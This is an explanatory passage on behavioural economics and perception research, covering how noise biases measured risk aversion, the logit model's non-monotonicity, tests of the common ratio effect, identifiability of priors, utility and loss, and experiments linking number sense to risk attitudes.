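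Another test is to tell people what payoffs to expect. A reference point based on expectations should respond to a credible description, whereas a perceptual code might adjust only through exposure. Frydman and Jin (2025), in *Adaptation Through Experience or Description?*, gave some participants such a description. They found strong evidence of efficient coding but no detectable effect of the description. This fits a code that adapts through exposure, but it does not exclude a reference point that adapts the same way. Frydman and Jin also suggest that experience may have quickly displaced any effect of the description.

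A sharper test would keep recent payoffs the same and change only how well people understand the gamble. It could give them more time to read the amounts, or help them consider each outcome separately before combining them. People who dislike falling short of a reference point should still dislike it after seeing the gamble clearly. If their caution comes from noisy perception of the amounts, it should decrease as the noise falls. Netzer and colleagues' agent would remain just as cautious if only the amounts became clearer, and its caution would disappear only once it stopped treating different outcomes as readings of a single reward.

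## How errors made after valuation bias estimates of risk aversion

Response noise enters after an agent has valued its options, for instance when its attention lapses or it presses the wrong key. A language model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its answers are, can have a similar effect. Response noise involves no shrinkage and does not move the 50% point, but researchers who count choices, or fit a model to choice frequencies, can still mistake it for an attitude to risk.

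### Random answers in a price list

Economists often measure risk aversion with a price list, a table of choices in which the risky option improves from one row to the next. In the ten-row list that Holt and Laury popularised, the safe option pays $2 or $1.60 and the risky option pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both options give their higher prize with the same probability, which rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. The risky option has the higher expected value once this probability passes about 45%, so a risk-neutral person chooses the safe option in the first four rows and the risky option in the last six.

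Researchers usually convert the number of safe choices into a coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which sets the curvature of the utility function

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or log x when γ = 1.

A γ of 0 means risk neutrality, and higher values mean more risk aversion. The square-root function from the first section has a γ of 0.5.

Suppose a risk-neutral person answers each row at random with probability e and otherwise picks the option with the higher expected value. A random answer is wrong half the time, so the expected number of safe choices is

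4(1 − e/2) + 6(e/2) = 4 + e.

Errors raise the number of safe choices because the person can err towards safety in six rows but towards risk in only four. Someone who tossed a coin in every row would average 5 safe choices, which would imply a γ between about 0.15 and 0.41 in a person who made no errors.

More generally, a person who would make n safe choices without errors makes n + e(5 − n) on average when errors occur. If a list is built so that a risk-neutral person would make 7 safe choices, errors lower the average to 7 − 2e, which looks like risk seeking. The formula resembles shrinkage towards a prior, but the 5 depends on the length of the experimenter's table, not on what the person expects.

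The size of the bias depends on where in the list people make errors. Under the logit choice rule, people err mostly where the options are nearly equal. With λ = 5 per dollar of expected value, a risk-neutral person picks the worse option about 30% of the time in the fourth and fifth rows, but still makes 3.98 safe choices on average because the errors nearly cancel. With λ = 1, errors spread over the whole list and the average rises to 4.30.

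In all these examples the person picks the better option more than half the time in every row, unless every answer is random. An experimenter who repeated each row many times could therefore find the right switching point from the majority answer in each row, but someone who goes through the list once gives only one answer per row.

### Cognitive ability and measured risk aversion

Several experiments had found that people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more risk averse. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, argued that this relation may be spurious. Even if everyone has the same preferences, people with lower scores will look more risk averse if they make more errors and a risk-neutral person would switch early in the list.

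To test this, Andersson and colleagues gave two different price lists to a random sample of Danish adults who took part online. They report in the working paper that a risk-neutral person makes 2 safe choices in the first list and 5 in the second. Most people are somewhat risk averse, which raises both numbers. With a γ of 0.25, about the average in the experiment, a person who makes no errors makes 3 safe choices in the first list and 6 in the second. Random answers change these numbers to 3 + 2e and 6 − e, so the same errors should look like more risk aversion in the first list and less in the second.

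The results followed this pattern. Participants also solved up to 20 puzzles with matrices of symbols. Those with higher scores tended to make fewer safe choices in the first list (a correlation of −0.073 among the 1,756 people analysed) and more in the second (0.114 among 1,142). The sign also reversed among the 905 people who appeared in both samples. All of these relations are weak, with a difference of one standard deviation in the test score corresponding to a difference of at most 0.2 safe choices.

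Andersson and colleagues then pooled the two lists and estimated γ and response noise together. When they assumed the same noise for everyone, each extra correct answer on the test lowered the estimated γ by 0.008, a marginally significant effect. When they let noise vary with the test score, the effect on γ shrank to 0.004 and was no longer significant, while higher scores clearly predicted less noise. The standard error was also 0.004, so the new estimate is compatible with the old one and does not establish that ability and risk preferences are unrelated. The reversal between the two lists is better evidence that errors distort the measure of risk aversion.

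Some of the tendency to switch near the middle may also be deliberate. Andersson and colleagues note that results from earlier experiments with lopsided lists fit a rule of thumb of switching near the middle of any list. Such a rule would produce the same reversal even if people made no slips.

Errors can hide a relation or create one. Older participants chose more noisily, and their slightly lower risk aversion appeared only when the model allowed for this. The links between γ and personality traits such as agreeableness barely changed, so the estimates of γ seem to reflect more than errors.

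### When the logit model predicts that more cautious people gamble more

Modelling the errors helps only if the model describes them well. The usual choice is to combine the utility function above with the logit rule, but Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed that this combination has a serious flaw. They call a model monotone if the predicted probability of choosing the riskier option always falls as risk aversion rises, and the logit model with constant relative risk aversion is not monotone.

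Take a choice between $2 for certain and an even chance of $1 or $4. At γ = 1 the two are equally good, because log 2 is the average of log 1 and log 4. Anyone with a higher γ prefers the sure $2, and its advantage in utility is

(1 − 2^(1−γ))² / (2(γ − 1)).

At γ = 3 the advantage is 0.141. If λ = 10, the log odds are 1.41 and the model predicts that the person takes the sure amount 80% of the time. At γ = 10 the advantage is only 0.055, and the prediction falls to 63%. The person with γ = 10 is far more averse to risk, but the model predicts that this person gambles almost twice as often (37% of the time versus 20%).

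| γ | Probability of the sure $2, logit model (λ = 10) | Probability of the sure $2, random γ (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 78% | 73% |
| 3 | 80% | 88% |
| 5 | 75% | 98% |
| 10 | 63% | over 99% |

The last column shows a remedy explained below. The logit predictions fall because a higher γ flattens the utility function at every amount above $1. The difference in utility between the options shrinks towards zero while the noise stays the same size, so the predicted probability of choosing either option approaches 50%.

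This problem arises because the unit of utility is arbitrary but affects the logit probabilities when λ is fixed. By convention, the standard formula sets the marginal utility of money to 1 when the person has $1, so the predictions depend on the currency unit. The probability of the safe choice peaks at a γ of about 2.8 if a researcher records the amounts in dollars, but at about 1.2 if the same amounts are in cents.

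Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in the working-paper version, prove that the problem arises for every pair of gambles that risk aversion ranks consistently, provided that neither gamble is better for everyone. The predicted probability of choosing the riskier gamble starts to rise once γ passes some level. As all the payoffs grow in proportion, this level falls towards the γ at which the two gambles are equally good. The proof also covers exponential utility and any errors that are independent and have the same distribution for both options.

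This causes two problems for estimation. First, different values of γ can produce the same choices. In the example, a person who takes the sure $2 three quarters of the time could have a γ of about 1.75 or of 5. Second, the estimates have a ceiling. Someone who always takes the sure $2 gets an estimate of 2.8, however cautious they are. If the researcher also estimates λ, the model can fit this person by raising λ, and the researcher would then mistake extreme caution for extreme consistency.

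### Putting the randomness in the preference

Apesteguia and Ballester propose a random-parameter model, in which γ itself varies from one choice to the next. On each occasion the person draws a value of γ plus a random error and picks the option that is better at that value. In the example, this means taking the sure $2 whenever the drawn value exceeds 1. If the errors follow a logistic distribution,

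P(sure $2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(γ − 1))),

where λ now measures how little γ varies. This probability always rises with γ, as the last column of the table shows, and it does not depend on the units of money or utility.

They compared the two models on 7,928 choices that 253 Danish adults had made in price lists. The logit model gave an average γ of 0.66 and the random-parameter model gave 0.75. Among the most risk-averse fifth, the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87, so the gap grew with risk aversion, as the theory predicts. The logit model's λ also rose from 0.28 in the full sample to 129 in this group, while the random-parameter model's λ hardly changed. Nobody knows these people's true γ, so the comparison shows how much the choice of model affects the estimates but cannot prove that the higher ones are correct.

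The remedy, the random-parameter model, rules out choosing an option that is worse at every γ. In the last row of each list, for example, the person chooses between two certain amounts, and the model gives the smaller one a probability of exactly zero. People do sometimes pick it, just as a few of Khaw and colleagues' subjects gambled when the sure amount was plainly better. Apesteguia and Ballester handle such choices by adding a tremble, a small probability that the person does the opposite of what they prefer. They estimate it at about 5%, so some response noise remains in the model. Their guarantee also excludes pairs of options for which the preference switches back and forth as γ rises. For those pairs, the probability of choosing the riskier option may not fall steadily with γ.

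Other fixes still add errors to the options' utilities but change the scale of those errors. Andersson and colleagues used Wilcox's version, which divides the difference in expected utility by the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes on offer. In the example, the scaled advantage of the sure $2 rises from 0.30 at γ = 3 to almost 0.50 at γ = 10, so the model correctly predicts that a more risk-averse person is more likely to choose it. Apesteguia and Ballester show that this fix can fail when the gambles involve more than three different outcomes.

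A researcher can also add the noise to certainty equivalents, which are in dollars. The gamble's certainty equivalent falls from $1.37 at γ = 3 to $1.08 at γ = 10, so the sure $2 looks better as γ rises. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, show that a model of this kind with exponential utility satisfies a relaxed version of monotonicity. They also argue that critics have demanded monotonicity in some choices where it is not clearly desirable.

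### Noise in tests of the common ratio effect

Response noise also complicates tests of expected utility. In a pair of problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, 80% of people chose 3,000 for certain (A) over an 80% chance of 4,000 (B), but 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 (D) over a 25% chance of 3,000 (C). The second problem multiplies both probabilities in the first by a common ratio of 0.25. The independence condition implies that anyone who prefers A to B also prefers C to D. Economists call the switch from A to D the common ratio effect, and prospect theory explains it by probability weighting.

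Under the logit rule, an expected-utility agent can show a weaker form of the effect. Multiplying both probabilities by 0.25 also multiplies the difference in expected utility by 0.25, but leaves the noise unchanged. If the log odds of choosing A are 2, the agent picks A 88% of the time and C only 62% of the time. If it prefers B just as strongly, it picks A 12% of the time and C 38%, so the effect reverses. Whether an experiment finds the effect therefore depends partly on its prizes.

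Noise can also hide a real preference of this kind. Suppose an agent's log odds of choosing A are −1, so it chooses A 27% of the time. Expected utility would predict log odds of −0.25 for C, which means choosing C 44% of the time. If the agent gives the scaled-down gamble D enough extra weight to lower the log odds for C to −1, it also chooses C 27% of the time, and an observer who compared only the two shares would miss the preference.

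*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) concludes that we can learn little about preferences from the existing choice data without strong assumptions about noise. In the 2022 appendix, McGranaghan and colleagues describe a population in which two thirds prefer A and C and the rest prefer B and D, so nobody violates expected utility. If the first group always picks A but chooses between C and D at random, and the second group makes no errors, then two thirds of the population choose A but only one third choose C.

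They also work out the limits of what noise can explain. If nobody errs more than half the time, and errors can be more common in either problem, a population in which 80% choose A can have as few as 30% choosing C. If everyone also errs at least as often in the scaled-down problem as in the original, the minimum is 40%. Kahneman and Tversky found that 35% chose C, which, leaving sampling error aside, contradicts expected utility under the second assumption but not the first.

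McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked for valuations as well as choices. In one task, people state the sure amount they find as good as B. In the other, they state how large C's prize must be for them to find C as good as D. If people maximize expected utility without noise, the two answers are the same. If noise adds a random dollar amount that averages zero, the average answers are still equal, even if one task is noisier. In an online experiment with 900 people, the valuations gave no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. The same people also made paired choices, where noise could produce the common ratio effect even among people whose valuations showed no such preference.

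Noise also affects valuations. Suppose an agent with utility function √x values an 80% chance of $100. The expected utility is 8, so the right answer is $64. If the agent misjudges the gamble's utility by 0.5 in either direction, its answers are $72.25 and $56.25, which average $64.25. If all probabilities in the task are multiplied by 0.25, the same error puts the answers four times as far apart, at $100 and $36, and they average $68. The McGranaghan appendix shows that this kind of noise, combined with concave utility, biases the averages towards a common ratio preference, so it cannot explain why the experiment found none.

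Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that other plausible patterns of noise could push the average valuations in either direction. They also question whether the logit model should be the noisy version of expected utility. If the randomness is in the utility function, as in a random-parameter model, multiplying both probabilities by 0.25 doesn't change which option is preferred, so A and C should be chosen equally often. A gap between the two shares would then be evidence against expected utility.

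They recommend a stricter test, in which the effect counts only if a majority chooses A and a majority chooses D. This test works under both kinds of noise because noise that only weakens a preference cannot turn a majority into a minority. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) collected 143 experimental designs in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*. Of these, 41% pass the stricter test and 7% show the reverse effect. In the choices from the 2024 experiment, each pattern appears in 10% of the designs.

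Part of this difference comes from the prizes and probabilities. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tried 3,645 combinations of them on a typical prospect-theory agent, which reversed its choice in only 10.5%. So a low rate in the 2024 data is unsurprising even if people have the preference. But the agent never reversed in the opposite direction, so this result does not explain why the reverse effect was equally common.

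The stricter test can also mislead when people differ. The mixed population in the McGranaghan appendix would pass it, although nobody in that population has a common ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test that allows such flexible noise can detect almost nothing. In 10,000 simulated experiments with a prospect-theory agent, that test rejected expected utility 3 times, while the stricter test rejected it 9,727 times.

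A larger experiment has since narrowed the disagreement. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, collected valuations and choices from 2,102 people across 20 combinations of probabilities. The valuations did reveal a common ratio preference when the common ratio was small, as in Kahneman and Tversky's problems. This preference weakened as the ratio rose and disappeared at the two largest ratios. Because people valued the same gambles more than once, McGranaghan and colleagues could estimate how much of the variation was noise. They attribute roughly half of the variation to real differences in preference.

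## Why choices alone cannot separate values from priors and noise

Collecting more choices between gambles reduces sampling error, but it cannot distinguish two different agents who would make the same choices however long the experiment ran. Statisticians say that values, priors and noise are identified if ideal, unlimited data of a given kind would single out one set of them.

### Two agents with identical choices

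Agent A is the risk-neutral agent from the model of noisy amounts. It perceives the logarithms of the prize X and the sure amount C with encoding noise ν and shrinks both signals towards the same prior, so that

P(A accepts) = Φ[(log(X/C) − β⁻¹ log(1/p)) / (√2 ν)].

Agent B perceives both amounts exactly but has the utility function x^k, which is concave when k is below 1. The gamble is worth pX^k to it and the sure amount is worth C^k. B's response noise is proportional to value, which means that it adds an independent normal error, with standard deviation τ, to the logarithm of each option's value. It gambles when

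log p + k log X + e_x > k log C + e_c,

where e_x and e_c are the two errors. Their difference has variance 2τ², so

P(B accepts) = Φ[(k log(X/C) − log(1/p)) / (√2 τ)].

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by k turns this into

P(B accepts) = Φ[(log(X/C) − k⁻¹ log(1/p)) / (√2 τ/k)].

If k = β and τ = βν, the two agents have the same formula. The derivation is this report's own, although Khaw and colleagues acknowledge a similar equivalence.

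With the values fitted to Mosteller and Nogee's subject (σ = 0.26 and ν = 0.07), B needs k = 0.932 and τ = 0.065. Both agents then choose an even chance of 10 cents over a certain 5 cents 31% of the time. They also match at every other prize, sure amount and probability, so no number of these choices could tell them apart.

The difference matters to anyone who acts for them. Suppose an adviser who reads amounts perfectly must choose between 5 cents for certain and an even chance of 10.2 cents. The adviser should gamble for A, which wants the higher average payment, but take the sure 5 cents for B, which would need a prize of 10.5 cents to value the two options equally.

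### Changing the noise

The agents' choices start to differ when the noise changes. If the noise rises while A's prior stays the same, A demands a higher premium, whereas B only becomes less consistent.

An agent can also combine both sources of caution. If it has utility x^k and shrinks noisy signals, its estimate of the prize's utility is proportional to e^(kβr_x), where r_x is its signal for the prize. The same constant of proportionality applies to the sure amount and cancels, which leaves

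required premium = (1/p)^(q − 1), where q = 1/(kβ) = (1 + ν²/σ²)/k.

At a single noise level, the 50% point identifies only the product kβ. The table, also derived here, compares A and B with a mixed agent that has a slightly concave utility function and a wider prior than A. All three demand the same premium on an even chance when ν is 0.07.

| Encoding noise ν | A (k = 1, σ = 0.26) | Mixed agent (k = 0.96, σ = 0.41) | B (k = 0.932, no shrinkage) |
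|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 0.07 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.14 | 1.22 | 1.12 | 1.05 |

The exponent q − 1 increases linearly with ν². At zero noise, it equals 1/k − 1, which depends only on utility. Once k is known, the slope gives σ, the spread of the prior. Two noise levels are therefore enough to recover k and σ, provided that ν can be inferred at each level from the steepness of the choice curve.

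Response noise complicates this because it flattens the curve as well. Let S be half the variance that the curve's steepness implies. If the agent also adds response noise τ to the logarithm of each value, then S = ν² + τ²q², and replacing ν² with σ²(kq − 1) gives

S = τ²q² + σ²kq − σ².

The experimenter can measure q from the 50% point and S from the steepness. S is a quadratic function of q, and three points determine a quadratic, so the experimenter can recover τ, σ and k by measuring q and S at three levels of encoding noise.

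Varying the probability of winning does not have this effect, because q is the same at every p. Varying only the response noise, for instance by changing a language model's sampling temperature, does not have this effect either, because it also leaves q unchanged.

Raising the noise is more informative than lowering it. Suppose A makes 100 choices near its 50% point at ν = 0.07 and another 100 at a second noise level. The shift in A's premium is about 5.4 times its standard error if the second level is 0.14, but only about 2.7 times if it is 0.035, even though A chooses more consistently at the lower noise level.

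These calculations depend on the prior staying fixed. In Frydman and Jin's efficient-coding model, a wider range of payoffs increases ν and σ together, so β and the premium do not change and A would look like B. A would also look like B if it did not notice the extra noise and kept correcting for the old amount. An agent that averages its signals before decoding them, as in Netzer and colleagues' model, causes the opposite confusion because it can remain cautious as the noise vanishes.

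Comparing different people is a poor substitute for changing one person's noise. Khaw and colleagues' subjects with flatter choice curves tended to have higher risk premiums, but this pattern could show the effect of noise only if all the subjects had the same utility function and prior. Otherwise, the less consistent subjects may have had more concave utility. The next section covers experiments that avoid this problem by changing the noise for the same person.

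### Trading the prior against the loss

Psychologists who study perception face the same difficulty in simpler tasks, such as estimating a duration or a speed. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, set out its general form. A person receives a signal r about a quantity s and reports the estimate a with the smallest expected loss. The loss function describes how bad each error is, so it does the job that utility does in a choice between gambles. The person minimises the sum, over all possible values of s, of

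prior(s) × likelihood(r | s) × loss(a, s).

The estimate depends on the prior, the likelihood and the loss only through their product. So multiplying the prior by any positive function of s and dividing the loss by the same function leaves every estimate unchanged. Changes in the likelihood can also be offset by changes in the prior or the loss.

Suppose a signal could have come only from 8 cents or 12 cents, and fits both equally well. Someone who thinks 8 cents is twice as common and wants to minimize average squared error should answer (2 × 8 + 12)/3, or about 9.33 cents. Someone who thinks the two amounts are equally common, but minds an error twice as much when the truth is 8 cents, should also answer 9.33. So should someone who has an even prior and treats all errors alike, but believes this signal is twice as likely when the amount is 8 cents as when it is 12.

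Agents A and B show a weaker form of the same problem. Their products of prior, likelihood and utility differ at particular amounts, but the averages that determine each choice always lead both agents to the same option.

Acerbi and colleagues describe several constraints that can rule out such exchanges. A theory of the noise may fix the shape of the likelihood, or the experimenter may measure one component separately or under different conditions. The experimenter can also pay for accuracy and assume that people adopt the loss function implied by the payments. This last constraint does not work for risk aversion, because paying people money does not show how much they value it.

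To find out which constraints help, Acerbi and colleagues simulated a person who reproduces time intervals drawn from a short range (494 to 847 milliseconds) and a long one (847 to 1,200 milliseconds). When they tried to recover the person's priors from 500 trials in each range, the estimates were considerably too narrow. Errors in sensing the interval and errors in pressing the key scatter the answers in similar ways, so the fit attributed some of one kind of error to the other. The fitted prior then shifted to compensate, which kept the relative weights of prior and signal roughly right.

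Using all 1,000 trials in one range improved the results only slightly. Measuring key-press errors separately removed most of the ambiguity, and this design had a 79% chance of being the best of the four compared for the short range. Surprisingly, the priors became harder to recover when the simulated person cared mainly about being almost exactly right.

The same method worked much better in a simulation of people judging speed at high and low contrast. It recovered the prior and most features of the noise fairly reliably, even when the fitted model allowed for people misjudging their own perceptual noise. Unlike the timing task, this task had two noise levels, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

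### Different beliefs that call for the same behaviour

In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) used this ambiguity to build a test. They call two prior–cost pairs metamers if the same behaviour is optimal under both. The term comes from colour vision, where physically different lights can look identical. If one person answers 9.33 cents because of their prior and another gives the same answer because of their loss function, their prior–cost pairs are metamers.

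An experimenter can switch a participant from one such pair to the other without telling them. A participant who has learned by trial and error only which responses work best has no reason to change, because the same responses are still best. A participant who tracks the prior and the cost separately has to relearn both. If one takes longer to learn than the other, the participant's responses should drift away from the best ones for a while and then return.

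Sohn and Jazayeri applied the test to two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian models. The results supported separate priors and costs when people reproduced time intervals, but not in a visuomotor rotation task, in which a cursor moves at an angle to the hand. A good Bayesian fit to settled behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a prior at all. If people learn their responses to gambles as they learned the rotation task, the question of how much of their caution comes from the prior may have no answer.

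Watching agents A and B make the same choices is not enough to run this test. The researcher has to change what they expect and what the outcomes are worth, then observe them before they adapt to the changes.

### What several noise levels can recover

Acerbi and colleagues remarked that identification in tasks with two options was largely unexplored. Choosing between a gamble and a sure amount is such a task. Wei and Hahn (2024) are more optimistic in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, which reports results for both estimates and two-option choices. Researchers who know the loss function can in principle infer both the prior and the encoding from behaviour, without assuming either in advance.

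The formula for the average error in judging a probability p, given earlier for Tong and colleagues' model, gives an idea of why. Rearranged, it becomes

d(log prior)/dp ≈ (average error − d(s²)/dp) / s²,

where s is now the typical error in the signal. If response noise is negligible, the scatter of a person's answers reveals s, and their average reveals the bias. Say that s is 5 percentage points everywhere and that estimates of 30% average 30.5%. The slope of the log prior is then 0.005/0.0025 = 2, so near 30% the person treats each further percentage point as about 2% more common than the one before.

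This formula assumes squared-error loss, and the same answers would imply a different prior under a different loss function. Wei and Hahn find that researchers who know neither the prior nor the loss can systematically confuse the two when inferring them from behaviour. Data from several noise levels resolve the confusion, whether the noise is in the stimulus or in the person's perception.

Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) explain in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* that more noise increases the influence of the prior on what a person believes but does not change the costs. Someone who throws a ball short of its target may expect targets to be closer than this one, or may want to save effort. Better light reduces the influence of expectations, so the shortfall should shrink if expectations caused it and remain if the thrower was saving effort. In simulations,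 Straub and colleagues found the prior and the cost easier to separate with 45 trials at each of two noise levels than with 90 trials at one level.

Straub and colleagues' method also makes richer loss functions practical to fit. Researchers often assume squared error because other losses require a slow numerical search for the best action at every step. Straub and colleagues instead trained a neural network to approximate the best action for a wide range of priors, noise levels and loss functions. Training took ten minutes, and the network then let them draw 20,000 plausible sets of parameters for a 60-trial dataset in about ten seconds.

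*People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026) reanalysed a variety of published experiments and found that squared error, the usual assumption, was not the best description of behaviour in any of them. Asymmetric costs always did better, and most of these included a cost of effort. A researcher who assumed squared error could have mistaken that effort cost for a prior. Similar mistakes can happen with gambles, where a researcher who assumes linear utility attributes all the caution to perception, and one who ignores perception attributes it all to utility.

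Niehues and colleagues also found that people's priors matched the actual stimuli well in most tasks. This finding and the learning in Tong and colleagues' dot task both fit poorly with the assumption that Khaw and colleagues' subjects did not adjust their prior to the payments on offer, although neither concerns amounts of money.

The 2025 preprint *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* contrasts its results with the pessimistic conclusions of earlier research. It concludes that Bayesian models are identifiable in principle under broad conditions, but that reliable recovery often requires several noise levels. Varying the noise can succeed only if researchers also limit the forms the loss function may take. If they multiply the prior by a function of s and divide the loss by the same function, the best estimate stays the same at every noise level, because the function does not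 depend on the noise.

Expected utility theory supplies such a limit for gambles, because the same utility function has to apply at every probability. Suppose that one agent has utility u and another has utility v, with u(0) = v(0) = 0, and that a change of prior by some function φ(X, C) exactly offsets the difference. Then

pu(X) − u(C) = φ(X, C) × [pv(X) − v(C)].

If this holds at two different probabilities, subtracting one equation from the other gives u(X) = φ(X, C)v(X), so u(C) = φ(X, C)v(C). The ratio of u to v is the same at any two amounts, which makes u and v the same utility function in different units. This argument, also new here, requires that the agent's prior about the amounts does not depend on the probability of winning.

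Gambles have another advantage over estimates when perceptual noise is low. If perception is perfect, people report the exact value under any sensible loss function, so their estimates reveal nothing about the loss. A gamble is still risky when the agent perceives it perfectly, so the agent's utility function still affects whether it accepts. An expected-utility agent that corrects properly for noise will therefore reveal its utility function through its choices as the noise approaches zero.

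### Why simplicity does not settle it

All of these results assume that the agent pursues its goals sensibly, given what it perceives. Researchers who want to learn human values from behaviour cannot assume this, because people make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without this assumption.

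They describe an agent as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, combined with a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, errors and biases. They assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so watching it longer cannot help.

Even this observer cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the observer follows on the agent's behalf, there is a possible reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

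Scientists usually escape such results by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they show that several absurd explanations are nearly as short as any that fit. Applied to an agent that prefers a certain 5 cents to an even chance of 10.5, these would be:

- The agent values nothing, and its planner always produces this behaviour.
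- The agent values doing exactly what it does in each situation, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent hates doing exactly what it does in each situation, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each absurd explanation is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation that fits the behaviour. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so a few extra instructions can run the shortest one, record the behaviour it generates, and build an absurd explanation from the record.

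A similar step reverses the agent's values. We can start with an explanation that seems reasonable, change the sign of every reward, and change the planner so that it treats each reward as its opposite. Under the new explanation, an agent that seemed to want money hates it and is very bad at avoiding it. Both explanations produce the same behaviour and need programs of about the same length, so a preference for simplicity gives little reason to choose between them.

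The proof does not hold for every programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language. In a contrived language, the reasonable explanation could be the shortest by far. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which the extra instructions are short. They also conjecture that reasonable explanations of human behaviour are much more complex than the absurd ones. Their reasons are that a reasonable explanation must specify the size of every bias, that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure that turns behaviour into values.

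The theorem also applies to the noise experiment. Suppose a third agent, C, perceives every amount exactly but has a utility function that depends on how hard the amounts are to read. When the display would give A encoding noise of 0.035, 0.07 or 0.14, C has utility x^0.98, x^0.93 or x^0.78, respectively. With matching response noise, C makes the same choices as A at all three levels, and one can extend the match to every other level. Changing the noise therefore cannot distinguish A from C, as it does A from B, without an assumption about what agents are likely to value.

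Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern which values are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient. They point to early work in which a program learns an agent's planner from the agent's behaviour. The program starts by assuming that the agent is close to rational apart from random errors, then adapts to the agent's systematic mistakes.

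They also give a reason to keep the assumptions few: a wrong model of what people want can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. For gambles, fairly weak assumptions can rule out some of the explanations. Assuming that the agent prefers more money to less rules out the reversed explanation. To rule out C, we can assume that the agent's utility for money does not depend on how legible the amounts are. An experimenter can then separate A from B by changing the noise while keeping the prior fixed. A defender of the preference account might reject the assumption about legibility, because some people may really dislike betting on amounts they can barely read, and C would describe them better.

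## Experiments that try to separate perception from preference

Noisy perception and a concave utility function can produce the same choices, so experimenters need more than choice data to distinguish them. They can measure how precisely people perceive numbers when no gamble is involved, make the amounts harder to perceive, remove the risk, or raise the stakes. The two explanations predict different results in each case.

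### Number sense measured outside the gambles

If people are cautious because they shrink their noisy estimates of amounts, those who are worse at telling numbers apart should demand higher risk premiums. In Khaw and colleagues' experiment, less consistent subjects did demand higher premiums, but both measures came from the same choices. García, Grueschow and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Risk Attitudes from the Precision of Mental Magnitude Representation*, measured the noise in a separate task, in which participants saw two clouds of coins and said which had more. Participants also chose between a sure amount and a 55% chance of a larger one. The amounts appeared as clouds of coins in half of these choices and as numerals in the other half.

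The published version, *Individual risk attitudes arise from noise in neurocognitive magnitude representations* (2023), adds brain imaging. Its 64 participants compared clouds of coins in a scanner and chose between gambles outside it. People who compared the clouds more precisely were closer to risk neutral. The correlation was 0.35 for gambles with coins and 0.28 for gambles with numerals, so precision accounts for about 12% and 8% of the variance in risk attitudes. Measurement error weakens such correlations, so the true relation is probably stronger. But with 64 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.28 runs from about 0.04 to 0.49.

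A correlation between people could also have other causes. Someone who compares clouds well may be better educated or richer, and may have a different utility function for that reason. The researchers also inferred the prior from the gambles instead of measuring it independently. García and colleagues found that people with a narrow prior for coins also had a narrow one for numerals, with a correlation of 0.90. A stable prior would explain this, but so would a stable preference for safety. Their model has no utility curve, so any caution that the noise cannot explain appears as a narrow prior.

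In the brain scans, patches of the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the head, each respond most strongly to a particular number. From this activity, the researchers could tell which of six numbers a person was looking at about 24% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. People with more precise signals on the right side were better at comparing clouds (a correlation of 0.42). They were also less risk averse when the gambles used coins (0.26), but with numerals, the format economists normally use, the correlation was only 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

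### Noise that varies within one person

Comparing a person with themselves removes most of these other causes. In *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference on parietal magnitude representations*, de Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) scanned 30 participants in two sessions each. Participants chose between a sure amount of 5 to 28 Swiss francs and a 55% chance of a larger prize, with the two amounts shown one after the other as clouds of dots. They had to remember the first amount, which should make their perception of it noisier and pull their estimate of it more strongly towards typical amounts.

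Suppose someone who cares only about expected money expects amounts of around 15 francs, with a shrinkage weight β of 0.8 for a remembered amount and 0.95 for one on the screen. They first see a prize of 9.1 francs, which they would have a 55% chance of winning, and then a sure 5 francs. The gamble is fair because its expected value is also 5 francs. Ignoring a small correction for remaining uncertainty, they perceive the prize as 10.1 francs and the sure amount as 5.3. The gamble therefore seems worth 5.5 francs, so they take it. If the amounts are 50.9 and 28 francs, the gamble is still fair, but they perceive the prize as 39.9 francs and the sure amount as 27.1. The gamble seems worth only 21.9 francs, so they refuse it.

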